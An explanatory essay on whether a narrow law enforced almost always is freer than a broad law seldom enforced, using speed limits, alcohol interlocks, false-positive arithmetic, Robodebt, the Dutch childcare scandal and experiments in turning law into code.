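# Is a narrow law that is always enforced freer than a broad law that is seldom enforced?

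## The question and the four legal orders behind it

A legal order is the law in force in a place together with the officials, courts and machines that enforce it. Legal orders differ in how much they prohibit and in how often people who break the law face any consequence, and the second difference can matter as much as the first. Having fewer prohibitions seems to make a country freer, while having a police force that sees everything seems to make it less free. These intuitions conflict when a country prohibits little but catches nearly everyone who breaks its laws. Legal scholars have discussed near-certain enforcement for some two decades under the name "perfect enforcement", but they have mostly asked how it would affect existing law, which prohibits a great deal. Their answers do not settle how it would affect a much shorter law.

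Traffic law is a concrete example, and Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) used it as the case study for an article on automated enforcement. The limit for cars on British motorways is 70 mph. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 44% of cars exceeded it in 2024 where traffic flowed freely, and 7% exceeded it by more than 10 mph. The Department measures speeds only where no junction, sharp bend or speed camera slows drivers, so it expects the share across the whole network to be lower. Drivers in England and Wales received 2.52 million fixed penalty notices for speeding in 2022. But a commuter who speeds to work and home again 220 days a year breaks the limit 440 times, so even if that commuter got a notice every year, the police would be penalising only one breach in 440.

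Suppose that Parliament raised the limit to 80 and used cameras on every motorway to fine every driver who exceeded it. If nobody changed speed, 37 of every 100 drivers would stop being offenders and 7 would be fined. A driver at 65 would notice no difference. A driver at 75 would no longer have to watch for patrol cars, while a driver at 85, who had nearly always gone unpunished, would be fined every time. Would British motorists be freer than before?

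The case is hard to judge because two things change at once. One is the law's scope, meaning how many acts it prohibits, how vaguely it describes them and whom it binds. Raising the speed limit from 70 to 80 narrows the scope. Replacing the number with a duty to "drive sensibly" would widen it, even though the statute might get shorter, because an officer could then object to almost any speed.

The other is the enforcement probability, the chance that someone stops or punishes a given breach. It applies to each breach, not each person, so a habitual speeder can face a tiny probability on each trip and still be fined every few years. Drivers also act on their own estimate of this probability, but only up to a point. In a survey of American drivers by the motoring organisation AAA (*Traffic Safety*, 2025), 58% believed that police would catch them at 15 mph over the limit, yet about half had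 driven that fast in the past month. Penalties do influence them. In a later AAA study, summarised in AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding*, 79% gave avoiding a ticket as a reason for slowing down and 72% gave avoiding a crash.

The contrast is starker for British lorries. In the Department for Transport figures, 34% of articulated lorries exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 36% on single carriageways under the national speed limit, but only 2% did so on motorways. The Department suggests this is likely because the law requires every heavy goods vehicle to carry a device that limits it to 56 mph, below its motorway limit.

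A third quantity, the sanction, stays fixed in the motorway case. The sanction is whatever an offender loses when caught, such as money, a licence or years in prison. It matters because a government can offset a change in the probability of enforcement by changing the sanction. If a £100 fine follows one breach in a thousand, speeding costs the driver ten pence a trip on average. A government short of police could, in theory, restore the deterrent by raising the fine to £100,000. Two legal orders are therefore comparable on scope and enforcement only if the same breach carries the same sanction in both.

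### Four combinations

In 2026, jerf, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, argued against treating enforcement as an administrative detail that comes after the real law. The example was an American 55 mph sign. The state can put up the sign and do nothing more, send an officer now and then, or have a robot enforce the limit to the exact mile per hour. The wording is the same in each case, but jerf calls these "three completely different policies in every way that matters." That seems right, so a description of a legal order needs to cover both what its laws say and how they are enforced.

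| | Low enforcement probability | Near-certain enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Many prohibitions | Broad-imperfect, or the "broad order": many people break some law, and few of them pay for it | Broad-perfect: the same long list, with a response to almost every breach |
| Few prohibitions | Narrow-imperfect: little law, and little done about those who break it | Narrow-perfect, or the "narrow order": a short list, with a response to almost every breach |

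The broad, seldom enforced order is the familiar one. Van Doren's *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* describes Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland, where the posted limit is 55 mph and a driver who kept to it would risk being hit from behind. Van Doren calls strict law with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", on the view that the strict text satisfies the activists who wanted it.

If freedom means only that officials leave people alone, two of the four combinations look easy to rank. Repealing some prohibitions without changing enforcement reduces interference, as does cutting enforcement without changing the prohibitions. So the narrow-imperfect order comes first and the broad-perfect order last. The other two are harder to compare. The narrow-perfect order has fewer prohibitions than the broad-imperfect order but more enforcement, and nothing so far determines how much of one difference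 makes up for how much of the other.

Even the easy ranking is less certain than it looks, because other people restrict freedom too. A law against robbery restrains robbers, but it also protects the people they would have robbed. A narrow-imperfect order whose police ignored most robberies might leave its people less free than a narrow order that stopped nearly all of them. The ranking is most reliable for prohibitions that protect nobody in particular.

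The answer also depends on what "freer" means, and two senses matter most. Freedom can mean the range of acts that nobody else prevents or penalises. It can also mean security against arbitrary power, the assurance that nobody holds an uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The driver at 75 on today's motorway has a good deal of the first kind, since almost every such trip ends without a penalty, but less of the second, because any patrol officer may pick out that car from the many others doing 75.

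### An example with 400 prohibitions and one with 20

This example uses invented numbers to separate how much a law prohibits from how often it is enforced. The broad order prohibits 400 acts and responds to 2% of breaches, while the narrow order prohibits 20 acts and responds to 99%. The 20 are the gravest of the 400, such as killing, assault, theft and fraud, so the narrow order prohibits nothing that the broad order allows. The sanction for each act is the same in both. Within each order, the enforcement probability is the same for every act and every person, and everyone knows it. For the moment, assume also that neither order treats a lawful act as a breach.

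Moving from the broad order to the narrow one lets people openly do 380 acts that were unlawful, though seldom punished, but they lose almost all chance of getting away with the other 20. Using the same figures, the broad-perfect order has 400 prohibitions with 99% enforcement, and the narrow-imperfect order has 20 with 2% enforcement.

No real country looks like this. Police everywhere put more work into a murder than into a dropped cigarette, and the probability of a penalty varies with the neighbourhood and the suspect. The 2% figure is hypothetical. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a law review essay, defends this kind of exercise when discussing its own thought experiment about an all-seeing government "Watcher". It concedes that holding everything else constant makes the results fictive, because the changes needed to build the Watcher would disrupt much else, but argues that isolating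 one factor can still reveal the direction of its effect.

### Why critics fear the broad-perfect order most

Critics of perfect enforcement usually have in mind something like 400 prohibitions enforced at 99%. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* opens in a near future of drones, street sensors and government AI, where months have passed without an American committing any crime, "from bank robbery to jaywalking to speeding." The scene is menacing because enforcement extends to minor offenses like jaywalking, while few readers would object to an end to bank robbery.

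The broad-perfect order would enforce laws against conduct that many people regard as normal. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement* predicts the collapse of informal economies, such as street vending without a permit and off-the-books building work. These survive because enforcement is incomplete, and poorer communities in particular depend on them. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing at TeachPrivacy, adds the examples of drug use and underage drinking, and thinks most people have drunk underage at some time. He assumes that everyone would want near-perfect enforcement against murder and kidnapping.

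Hawaii tried the change with a single law. From 2000, in Solove's account, the state's transport department mounted cameras on vans and ticketed every driver they caught six miles per hour over the limit. Accidents and deaths fell where the vans operated, though Solove also mentions a study of traffic cameras in Washington, D.C., that found no such effect. A local journalist called the scheme "possibly the most hated public policy initiative in Hawaii history", and it ended in 2002. Solove hypothesizes that drivers, who supported the limit in general but often broke it, resented the efficiency itself and the impersonality of the machine. One scheme cannot establish that, but it would fit with the fact that even people who thought the cameras worked disliked them.

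The broad-perfect order is also the easiest of the near-certain orders to reach, because no legislature has to vote for it. jerf points out that governments have centuries of law whose drafters half-consciously assumed that enforcement would be difficult and expensive. When enforcement becomes cheap, those laws have effects their drafters never considered. A country would need the same machines to reach the narrow order, and would also have to repeal most of its prohibitions. Another commenter in that discussion said the law would have to be simplified first, and doubted that this was possible.

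In *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, Calo uses speculative history to explore how far technology can extend the reach of an unchanged statute. The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover set up to find out why Prohibition was failing, concluded that the government could not stop everyone from drinking. A few years later, a doctor at a chemical plant noticed that workers exposed to disulfiram, a compound used in making rubber, fell ill when they drank alcohol, and that most of them gave up drinking. Disulfiram dissolves in water, and Calo asks whether federal agents would have put it in Chicago's supply if the discovery had come earlier. Calo thinks they probably would not have, since regulation of that sort would not have occurred to anyone at the time. If they had, though, Prohibition would have become far more intrusive with no change to the statute.

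An argument against the broad-perfect order need not count against the narrow one. If the problem with enforcing every drug law is that the drug laws are bad, repealing them solves it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, sets this kind of objection aside early because it persuades only people who already dislike the law. Some of his other objections apply to 20 prohibitions as well as to 400, though perhaps with less force. Officials would enforce their mistakes as thoroughly as their sound judgments, and the state would no longer need the cooperation of many people to exercise its power.

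### Where the phrase "perfect enforcement" comes from

The idea grew out of a worry about software. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig recalled how talks by science-fiction writers had alarmed an audience a few years earlier. He remarked that what they described was no longer fiction, and that the internet could become "the perfect space of regulation". In a magazine article the next year, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) identified the regulator as code, meaning the software and hardware that determine how easy it is to keep a secret online or to censor someone. Lessig thought that people who equate liberty with freedom from government would fail to see this regulation.

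Zittrain's 2008 chapter turned the worry into an account of enforcement through "tethered appliances", devices that the maker can still alter after selling them. Its leading case is a patent suit that the video-recorder company TiVo won against the satellite broadcaster EchoStar. In August 2006 a federal court in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units that customers already had, which meant doing so by remote signal in millions of homes. The order was on hold pending an appeal when Zittrain wrote. Until then, law had "flexible borders", in Zittrain's phrase, partly because police and prosecutors could choose when to act and partly because outlaws existed. Control of the device reduces that flexibility, whether the controller designs it to prevent the forbidden act, alters it later or uses it to watch the owner. Zittrain published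 a companion chapter, *Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet*, the same year.

Also in 2008, Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* applied the phrase beyond tethered devices. Her examples include cameras that photograph cars running red lights, bars that record information from customers' driving licences, and a recording-industry body that uses automated crawlers to search the web for illegal music files. Private firms do much of this enforcing. The article's subtitle, *When To Limit And When To Use Technology*, suggests that the answer depends on the case. Later writers who took up Mulligan's work include Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, on how legal systems develop, and Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, on AI that would perfect both the rules and obedience to them.

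By November 2026 the discussion had moved from music files to the policing of city streets. In a forthcoming article, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, asks readers to imagine police systems that detect virtually every crime committed outside the home. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Tokson on Artificial Intelligence and Near-Total Law Enforcement* (2026). Tokson expects such systems to deter nearly all crime, but also to threaten privacy and enable authoritarian abuse on an unprecedented scale. Countries including the United States already run networked cameras that use AI to monitor cities and detect crimes. Tokson uses the term "near-total" where earlier writers used "perfect", and the abstract describes law enforcement as moving gradually along a "spectrum from partial to total."

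## Perfect enforcement: certain punishment, prevention and error

Perfect enforcement, in which every breach meets a response, is the far end of Tokson's spectrum. To enforce a law, a person or machine has to detect an act, identify who did it, judge whether it was a breach, and respond. A breach has consequences only if all four steps succeed, so one weak step is enough to keep the probability of enforcement low. If detection, identification and judgment each work 99% of the time, but the office that issues penalties has staff for only a tenth of the cases, fewer than one breach in ten has any consequence.

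### What each step requires

Automating detection requires a sensor or a record wherever the act can take place. Some conduct creates its own record. Employers report wages to the tax office, and anyone who uploads a video gives the platform a copy. An assault in a kitchen leaves no such record unless the room has a camera or a microphone. How much surveillance near-certain detection needs therefore depends on which acts the law prohibits as well as how many. Several of the narrow order's 20 grave crimes mostly happen indoors.

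Identification ties the act to a person. A roadside camera reads a number plate, which identifies the car but not the driver, so British law requires the registered keeper to say who was driving.

Judgment is usually the hardest step to automate, because somebody must first turn the law into a test that a computer can run. Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, uses the example of software that records working hours for much of the American hourly workforce. Federal law is unclear about how to count the time when an employee arrives early or leaves late, but the programmer has to choose an answer, which then applies at every firm that buys the software. In Morse's hypothetical case, the software deducts two fifteen-minute breaks a day that employees actually work through. At $10 an hour, each employee loses about $1,000 a year and 10 million of them lose $10 billion, whereas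 the same mistake by a payroll clerk would affect only one payroll.

The last step, the response, is already close to automatic for some offences. Custers notes that in many countries a speeding fine goes from camera to printed penalty with little or no human involvement. Number-plate readers automate the earlier steps but leave the response to officers. They produce so many alerts that officers, unable to follow them all up, frequently turn them off. Custers adds that such a backlog can lead private companies to act instead of the authorities, as when a platform blocks users whom the police have no time to pursue.

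### Punishing an act or making it impossible

Certain punishment, such as a fine for every offence, leaves the prohibited act possible and penalises it afterwards. Prevention makes the act impossible, which changes what the four steps involve. If a car will not start for a drunk driver, no official has to identify the driver or send a penalty. But detection and judgment must happen in the seconds before the trip, and a wrong judgment takes effect before anyone can contest it.

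In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the legal scholar Michael Rich calls government measures of this kind "impossibility structures" and defines them by three features. First, the government must be responsible for them, so a homeowner's window bars do not count, although a law requiring bars on every window would. Second, they must make the crime practically impossible, whereas ordinary enforcement makes it inadvisable. Third, they must apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is likely to offend. A rule that puts a breath-test ignition lock in every new car is therefore an impossibility structure, while a judge's order that a convicted drunk driver fit one is traditional crime control.

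Rich illustrates the second feature with a red light. A camera that photographs every driver who runs the light is still a deterrent, because it works by giving drivers a reason to stop. A device that senses the light and applies the brakes works regardless of the driver's reasons. Mulligan had listed prevention and surveillance as separate kinds of perfect enforcement, and Rich criticises Mulligan for then failing to consider them separately.

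Preventive measures rarely make an offence literally impossible, however. Custers says speed bumps make speeding physically impossible, but a driver willing to damage the suspension can still take one fast. Rich requires only that the offence be effectively impossible, so prevention also has a probability of enforcement. The 56 mph limiter on British lorries seems to meet all three of Rich's conditions, but it applies the same limit on every road. It stops a lorry from lawfully doing 58 mph on a motorway, where the limit for heavy goods vehicles is 60, and does not stop one from doing 40 in a 30 mph zone.

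Rich argues that such structures have benefits beyond preventing the harm that the crimes would have caused. If nobody commits the crime, the state need not investigate, prosecute or imprison anyone, and imprisonment alone cost a little under $24,000 a year per prisoner when Rich wrote. The would-be offender keeps a job and a family life that prison might have ended. Police no longer stop innocent people on suspicion of that offence. Officers also no longer choose which offenders to pursue, so race or personal dislike cannot influence them.

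On the other side, Rich counts the lost ability to break the law as a drawback, while noting that American courts recognise no right to commit crimes. The device also burdens people who had no intention of breaking the law. Unless it is perfectly tailored, it will block some lawful conduct close to the crime, and it may require everyone to do something extra to show that they are not offending, such as taking a breath test before every trip. Shortening the list of prohibitions does not remove these drawbacks, because they come from the device and not from the number of laws.

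Drivers rejected an impossibility structure in the 1970s. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) briefly required new cars to have an interlock that stopped them from starting until the seat belt was fastened. After a public outcry, including complaints about "Big Brotherism", Congress took away the agency's power to require it.

### Alcohol sensors and speed warnings in 2026

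Rich's test case is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a research programme that NHTSA and a carmakers' safety coalition began in 2008. It is developing one sensor that analyses the driver's breath and another that works by touch. The potential benefit is large. About 30% of American traffic deaths in 2023, or 12,429, occurred in crashes where at least one driver was at or above the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood.

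In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress directed NHTSA to require such technology in new cars. The equipment must either monitor how a person is driving or measure blood alcohol, and must prevent or limit driving when it finds a problem. It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. The final rule was due in November 2024, and the Act allows an extension of up to three years.

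The rule does not exist yet. In February, NHTSA wrote in a report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), that no vehicle in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit, and it gave no date for a rule. *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026) reported that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a standard by late October. How the car should respond is also unsettled. Refusing to start is probably effective if the system detects alcohol before the car moves, but stopping in a live traffic lane could itself cause a crash.

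Opponents in Congress have meanwhile tried to stop it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment that would have cut off funding for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan* (2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee approved, by 34 to 27, a spending bill that would block the money after all, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). A bill to repeal the mandate outright followed in July, on grounds of privacy and cost, which McGreevy (2026) covered in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

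The European Union has a much weaker system in use, called intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera and GPS data to work out the speed limit and show it to the driver. In July 2024 it became mandatory on new vehicles sold in the EU, according to IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026). Drivers can override it, according to GB News' *Driving law changes introducing EU speed limiters to all new cars*, so it neither punishes nor prevents speeding.

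Its errors already matter, though. IOTA describes road tests in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, found that the EU's approval test measures accuracy over the distance travelled and can miss how the system performs at key moments. A car that showed the right limit for 19 miles out of 20 but got it wrong for the first stretch of every village would score 95%, yet be wrong where a driver most needs it. Thatcham worries that drivers who lose confidence in the system will turn it off. *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), a provision of the EU regulation behind the system, requires the European Commission to evaluate the system's error rate in real driving. The Commission has committed to evaluating that regulation in 2027, which ETSC (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, welcomed.

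The system may soon become preventive. In July 2026 two motoring publications reported that the Commission was working on a rule that would require cars, by 2030, to slow down automatically when they exceed the limit. Caradisiac's *L’Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026) called the idea dangerous, and Auto Świat's *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy* attributed the report to leaks. The Commission has not confirmed the plan. If it goes ahead, a misread sign that now produces a wrong warning could make a car brake on a motorway.

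### Why half of the accusations can be wrong

An enforcement system can miss a breach, and it can also produce a false positive by treating a lawful act as a breach. Perfect enforcement as defined above rules out missed breaches but doesn't limit false positives. For example, a car that never started for anyone would prevent all drunk driving, but it would also prevent sober people from driving.

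Suppose a system screens 10 million acts, of which 10,000 are breaches. It catches 99% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful acts. That means it flags 9,900 breaches and 9,990 of the 9,990,000 lawful acts. Slightly more than half of the 19,890 acts it flags are lawful, even though it classifies 99.9% of all 10 million acts correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common breaches are. The next table keeps the same system and changes only that.

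| Breaches among 10 million acts | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 91% |

If near-certain enforcement deters people, breaches become rarer, and a larger share of the people the system accuses are therefore innocent. An official who learned to trust the system in its first year, when most of its flags were correct, would have much less reason to trust it in its fifth.

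Enforcing a law less often reduces the number of lawful acts wrongly flagged, but not their share of all flags. Suppose that police with the same accuracy examined a random 2% of the 10 million acts. They would correctly flag about 198 breaches and wrongly flag about 200 lawful acts, so about 9,800 fewer innocent people would have to defend themselves than if police examined every act. Real police do not choose at random, and the share of mistakes would fall if they had good grounds for suspicion and rise if they were prejudiced.

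The number of prohibitions also affects how often enforcement goes wrong. Suppose a system checked every act against every prohibition, with an independent 0.1% chance of error each time. It would wrongly flag about 2% of lawful acts with 20 prohibitions and about 33% with 400. The second figure is far too high for a real system, which would check an act only against relevant prohibitions, but a shorter law does leave fewer chances for error. The narrow order also has a disadvantage, because its 20 prohibitions cover grave and mostly rare crimes. That puts it near the bottom row of the table, and a mistaken accusation of murder does far more damage than a mistaken parking ticket.

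Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a drunk-driving detection system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. That looks too low. If the 99.9% applies to each trip, there would be about 227 million errors. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. A system that was 99.9% accurate on drunk and sober drivers alike would stop nearly all of those trips, along with about 227 million sober ones. Someone who made 1,000 trips a year, all sober, could expect the system to block about one of them. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to be close to 99.9% accurate.

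Many drivers may find one refusal a year acceptable if it saves several thousand lives, but that depends on what the refusal involves. A driver who can blow into a second sensor and leave two minutes later loses little, while one who has to get a child to hospital from a farmhouse at night may lose a great deal.

Human review reduces false positives, but it usually leaves some breaches unpunished. In the example of 10 million acts, suppose that reviewers dismiss 90% of the wrong flags and uphold 95% of the correct ones. The number of innocent people who face a penalty falls from 9,990 to 999, and the share of breaches that bring a penalty falls from 99% to 94%. To keep that share at 99%, a government would have to drop the review or find reviewers who uphold every correct flag.

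### Who pays for the mistakes

These calculations assume that somebody eventually finds out which flags were wrong. That depends mostly on whether the accused can appeal and whether anyone learns from the result. Three large systems have handled this very differently.

YouTube's Content ID is probably the most heavily used automated enforcement system in the world, though it falls outside Rich's definition because it is private. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and the software compares every upload with them. If they match, the owner's standing instructions determine whether YouTube blocks the video, pays its advertising income to the owner or only tracks its audience. The software matches sounds and images but cannot determine whether a reviewer's ten-second clip is a lawful quotation, so it largely skips the judgment step.

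YouTube's first copyright transparency report lists about 722 million Content ID claims for January to June 2021, and the yearly total had passed two billion by 2024. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of the claims in that first half-year, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. If every claim that was successfully disputed was a mistake, the system made at least 2.2 million mistakes in six months, about 0.3% of its claims. That figure may be too high, because some owners may have lost disputes over correct claims by missing the deadline to respond. The 99.5% of claims that nobody disputed are a bigger uncertainty. Most were probably correct, but some uploaders with a good case may have decided that a few pounds of advertising income were not worth the trouble of a dispute.

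The appeal procedure gives uploaders another reason not to dispute a claim. A dispute goes first to the copyright owner who made the claim, and the owner has 30 days to answer. If the owner refuses and the uploader appeals, the owner can respond with a formal removal request. That puts a strike on the channel, and three strikes can close it. YouTube holds the advertising money during a dispute and pays it to the winner, so an uploader who disputes promptly and wins may lose only time. But a video about last night's match can lose most of its audience during a month of waiting.

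Australia's Robodebt scheme was far cruder, and its targets had less to fall back on. From 2016 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals, so the software divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claim benefits in the second half and truthfully report no income. The software would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight of the claim, and the student would appear to owe money.

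The department asked people to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, it treated the average as proof and could send debt collectors. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received an initial letter turned out to owe nothing after they supplied more information. That error rate covered only people who managed to answer. The law did not allow officials to establish a debt by averaging alone, so every debt based only on an average was unlawful, even if the person had been overpaid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that.

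Successful appeals cancelled individual debts without ending the method that produced them. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not take the cases to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. It dropped those debts but kept using averaging until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation.

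In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, appeals failed even for the individual. The tax administration paid childcare benefits in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory. A 2021 Amnesty International investigation found that the officials reviewed these applications without being told why they had scored highly.

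The response then did more damage than the scoring. If parents could not document part of what they had paid for childcare, the administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, even though the undocumented sum might be a few hundred. Some of these parents had broken no rule, while others had made small mistakes, so "false positive" describes only part of what went wrong. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed before then lost. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each of them at least €30,000. The number of victims cannot be used to calculate the model's error rate, because the harsh recoveries began years before the model was introduced.

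Dutch and Australian taxpayers eventually paid for much of the error, but only after the people wrongly accused had borne the losses for years. In Morse's thought experiment, the maker of the compliance software would pay first. Once a regulator found one mistake, the maker would be liable for the same mistake in every other case, without proof of fault, and would pass the cost on in its prices. Morse has private firms in mind, but if the idea had applied to a government's own software, the first tribunal ruling against averaging in 2017 would have counted for everyone with such a debt. Morse also names a drawback, which is that individuals would lose some control over their own claims. A collective ruling in the department's favour could have ended thousands of good cases at once.

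## Narrow law: few prohibitions or precise ones

The narrow order has so far been a list of 20 prohibitions, but people also call a law narrow when its wording is exact or when it binds few people. A law can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. "Nobody may behave badly in public" is a single prohibition that covers an enormous range of conduct. A tax code can be exact and still contain thousands of duties. A curfew that keeps one convicted burglar at home from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. is exact and binds one person, but during those hours it prohibits nearly everything the burglar might do outdoors.

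The number of prohibitions in a law is a poor measure of how much it prohibits. A legislature could replace the broad order's 400 prohibitions with one, "do nothing without a permit", and leave people far less free. Twenty prohibitions make a narrow law only if each covers a limited class of acts, as the bans on killing and theft do.

Applying a law to fewer people is the most doubtful way to narrow it. Few would call a country freer because its ban on street vending applied only to foreigners. Such a ban might also be easier to pass than one that applied to everyone, since voters would not have to obey it.

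### Rules and standards

Exact wording matters most when a machine enforces the law. Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what counts as compliance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of a 45 mph speed limit and the requirement that an American president be at least 35. A standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, calls for judgment. A grocer has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and how long that is may depend on how busy the shop was and where the spill was.

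The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before anyone acts, but they leave much of a standard's content to whoever applies it. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to use, so a rule saves work overall when the same situation comes up often. On this account, near-certain enforcement strengthens the case for rules. If people breach a standard a million times a year, raising enforcement from 2% to 99% of breaches increases the number of judgments officials must make from 20,000 to 990,000.

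Making a law more exact can make it fit its purpose less well, though. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher of law Frederick Schauer pointed out that a rule generalises from its purpose, so it covers some cases outside that purpose and misses some within it. A 70 mph limit meant to prevent dangerous driving catches a careful driver doing 75 on an empty motorway and permits a tired one to do 69 in fog.

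The wording of a law can also leave cases undecided. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought a word like "vehicle" has a settled core of meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around it. Lon Fuller, an American critic, replied with a case that seemed to belong to the core. Some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to decide whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. A warden at the gate can ask that question when the truck arrives. If the park instead installs a barrier that drops whenever a sensor detects a motor vehicle, whoever programs it has to decide in advance about the memorial,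 the ambulance and the mobility scooter.

### What a programmer has to decide

Merigoux (2022) points out in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that a programmer who turns a law into a test for a computer has to capture both its letter and its intent. Few statutes are exact enough for the programmer to do this by copying the text.

*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews and observation, found that Major League Baseball took seven years to automate the strike zone, even though the zone's definition seems to need no interpretation. The strike zone is the space over home plate through which a pitch must pass to count against a batter who does not swing. The rulebook puts its top midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and its bottom just below the kneecap, with the batter in a hitting stance.

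The machine enforces a different zone. The league could not measure a crouching batter reliably enough, so it set the top of the zone at 53.5% of the batter's standing height and the bottom at 27%, or about 38.5 and 19.4 inches from the ground for a six-foot batter. It chose those percentages after seeing how different settings changed the number of strikeouts and walks, partly because fans want more action. It also replaced the rulebook's solid box with a flat plane above the middle of the plate. A sharply dropping curveball that clips the box is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball, and players disliked it when the machine called it a strike. Wang and colleagues argue that such technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it.

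An experiment on speeding produced much wider disagreement. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and three academics from the US Military Academy at West Point described it in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 conference paper that later became a chapter of *Robot Law*. They gave 52 student programmers the recorded speeds of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Working alone, each programmer had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

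The programmers worked in three groups with different instructions. One had to implement "the letter of the law", and another its intent. The third received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed the specification.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same drive, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in the hour. At most two police cars watched that route on any given day, and often none did.

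The programs differed because continuous data required the programmers to make decisions that an officer with a speed gun never has to make. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends a minute over the limit, that could be one offence or sixty. The programmers also had to decide whether a longer spell was more serious and whether to allow a margin. On hills the car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set at the limit, which is a good reason to allow some margin but does not determine how much. The written specification reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and the one who agreed wanted a secret exception for herself.

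Police enforce a higher speed limit than the posted one. Alain Kornhauser, a transport researcher at Princeton, complains in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that driving laws come with a "wink". He asks why the posted limit is 55 rather than 64 when everyone knows that 64 is all right. Posting 64 would give a programmer a usable number and make little difference to most drivers.

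Numbers alone do not make a law safe to automate, however. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) warns that numerical provisions written in ordinary language can imply wild mathematical behaviour, with examples mainly from European traffic regulations. The EU's specification for tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, for example, counts a whole minute as driving if the driver was driving in the minute before and the minute after. A driver in a queue who moves only every other minute is therefore recorded as driving without a break.

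Adding a lawyer to the programming team may not help much either. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, had 15 teams turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that tells users how the law applies to them. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Even those teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and overstated how strict the law is, and the participants did not recognise the errors. If professional developers err in the same direction, automating a law could broaden it without a vote in the legislature.

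### Can a machine apply a standard?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold the traditional view that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that a provision requiring judgment needs a human decision-maker. Language models have weakened that view because they can apply a standard without anyone first turning it into numbers.

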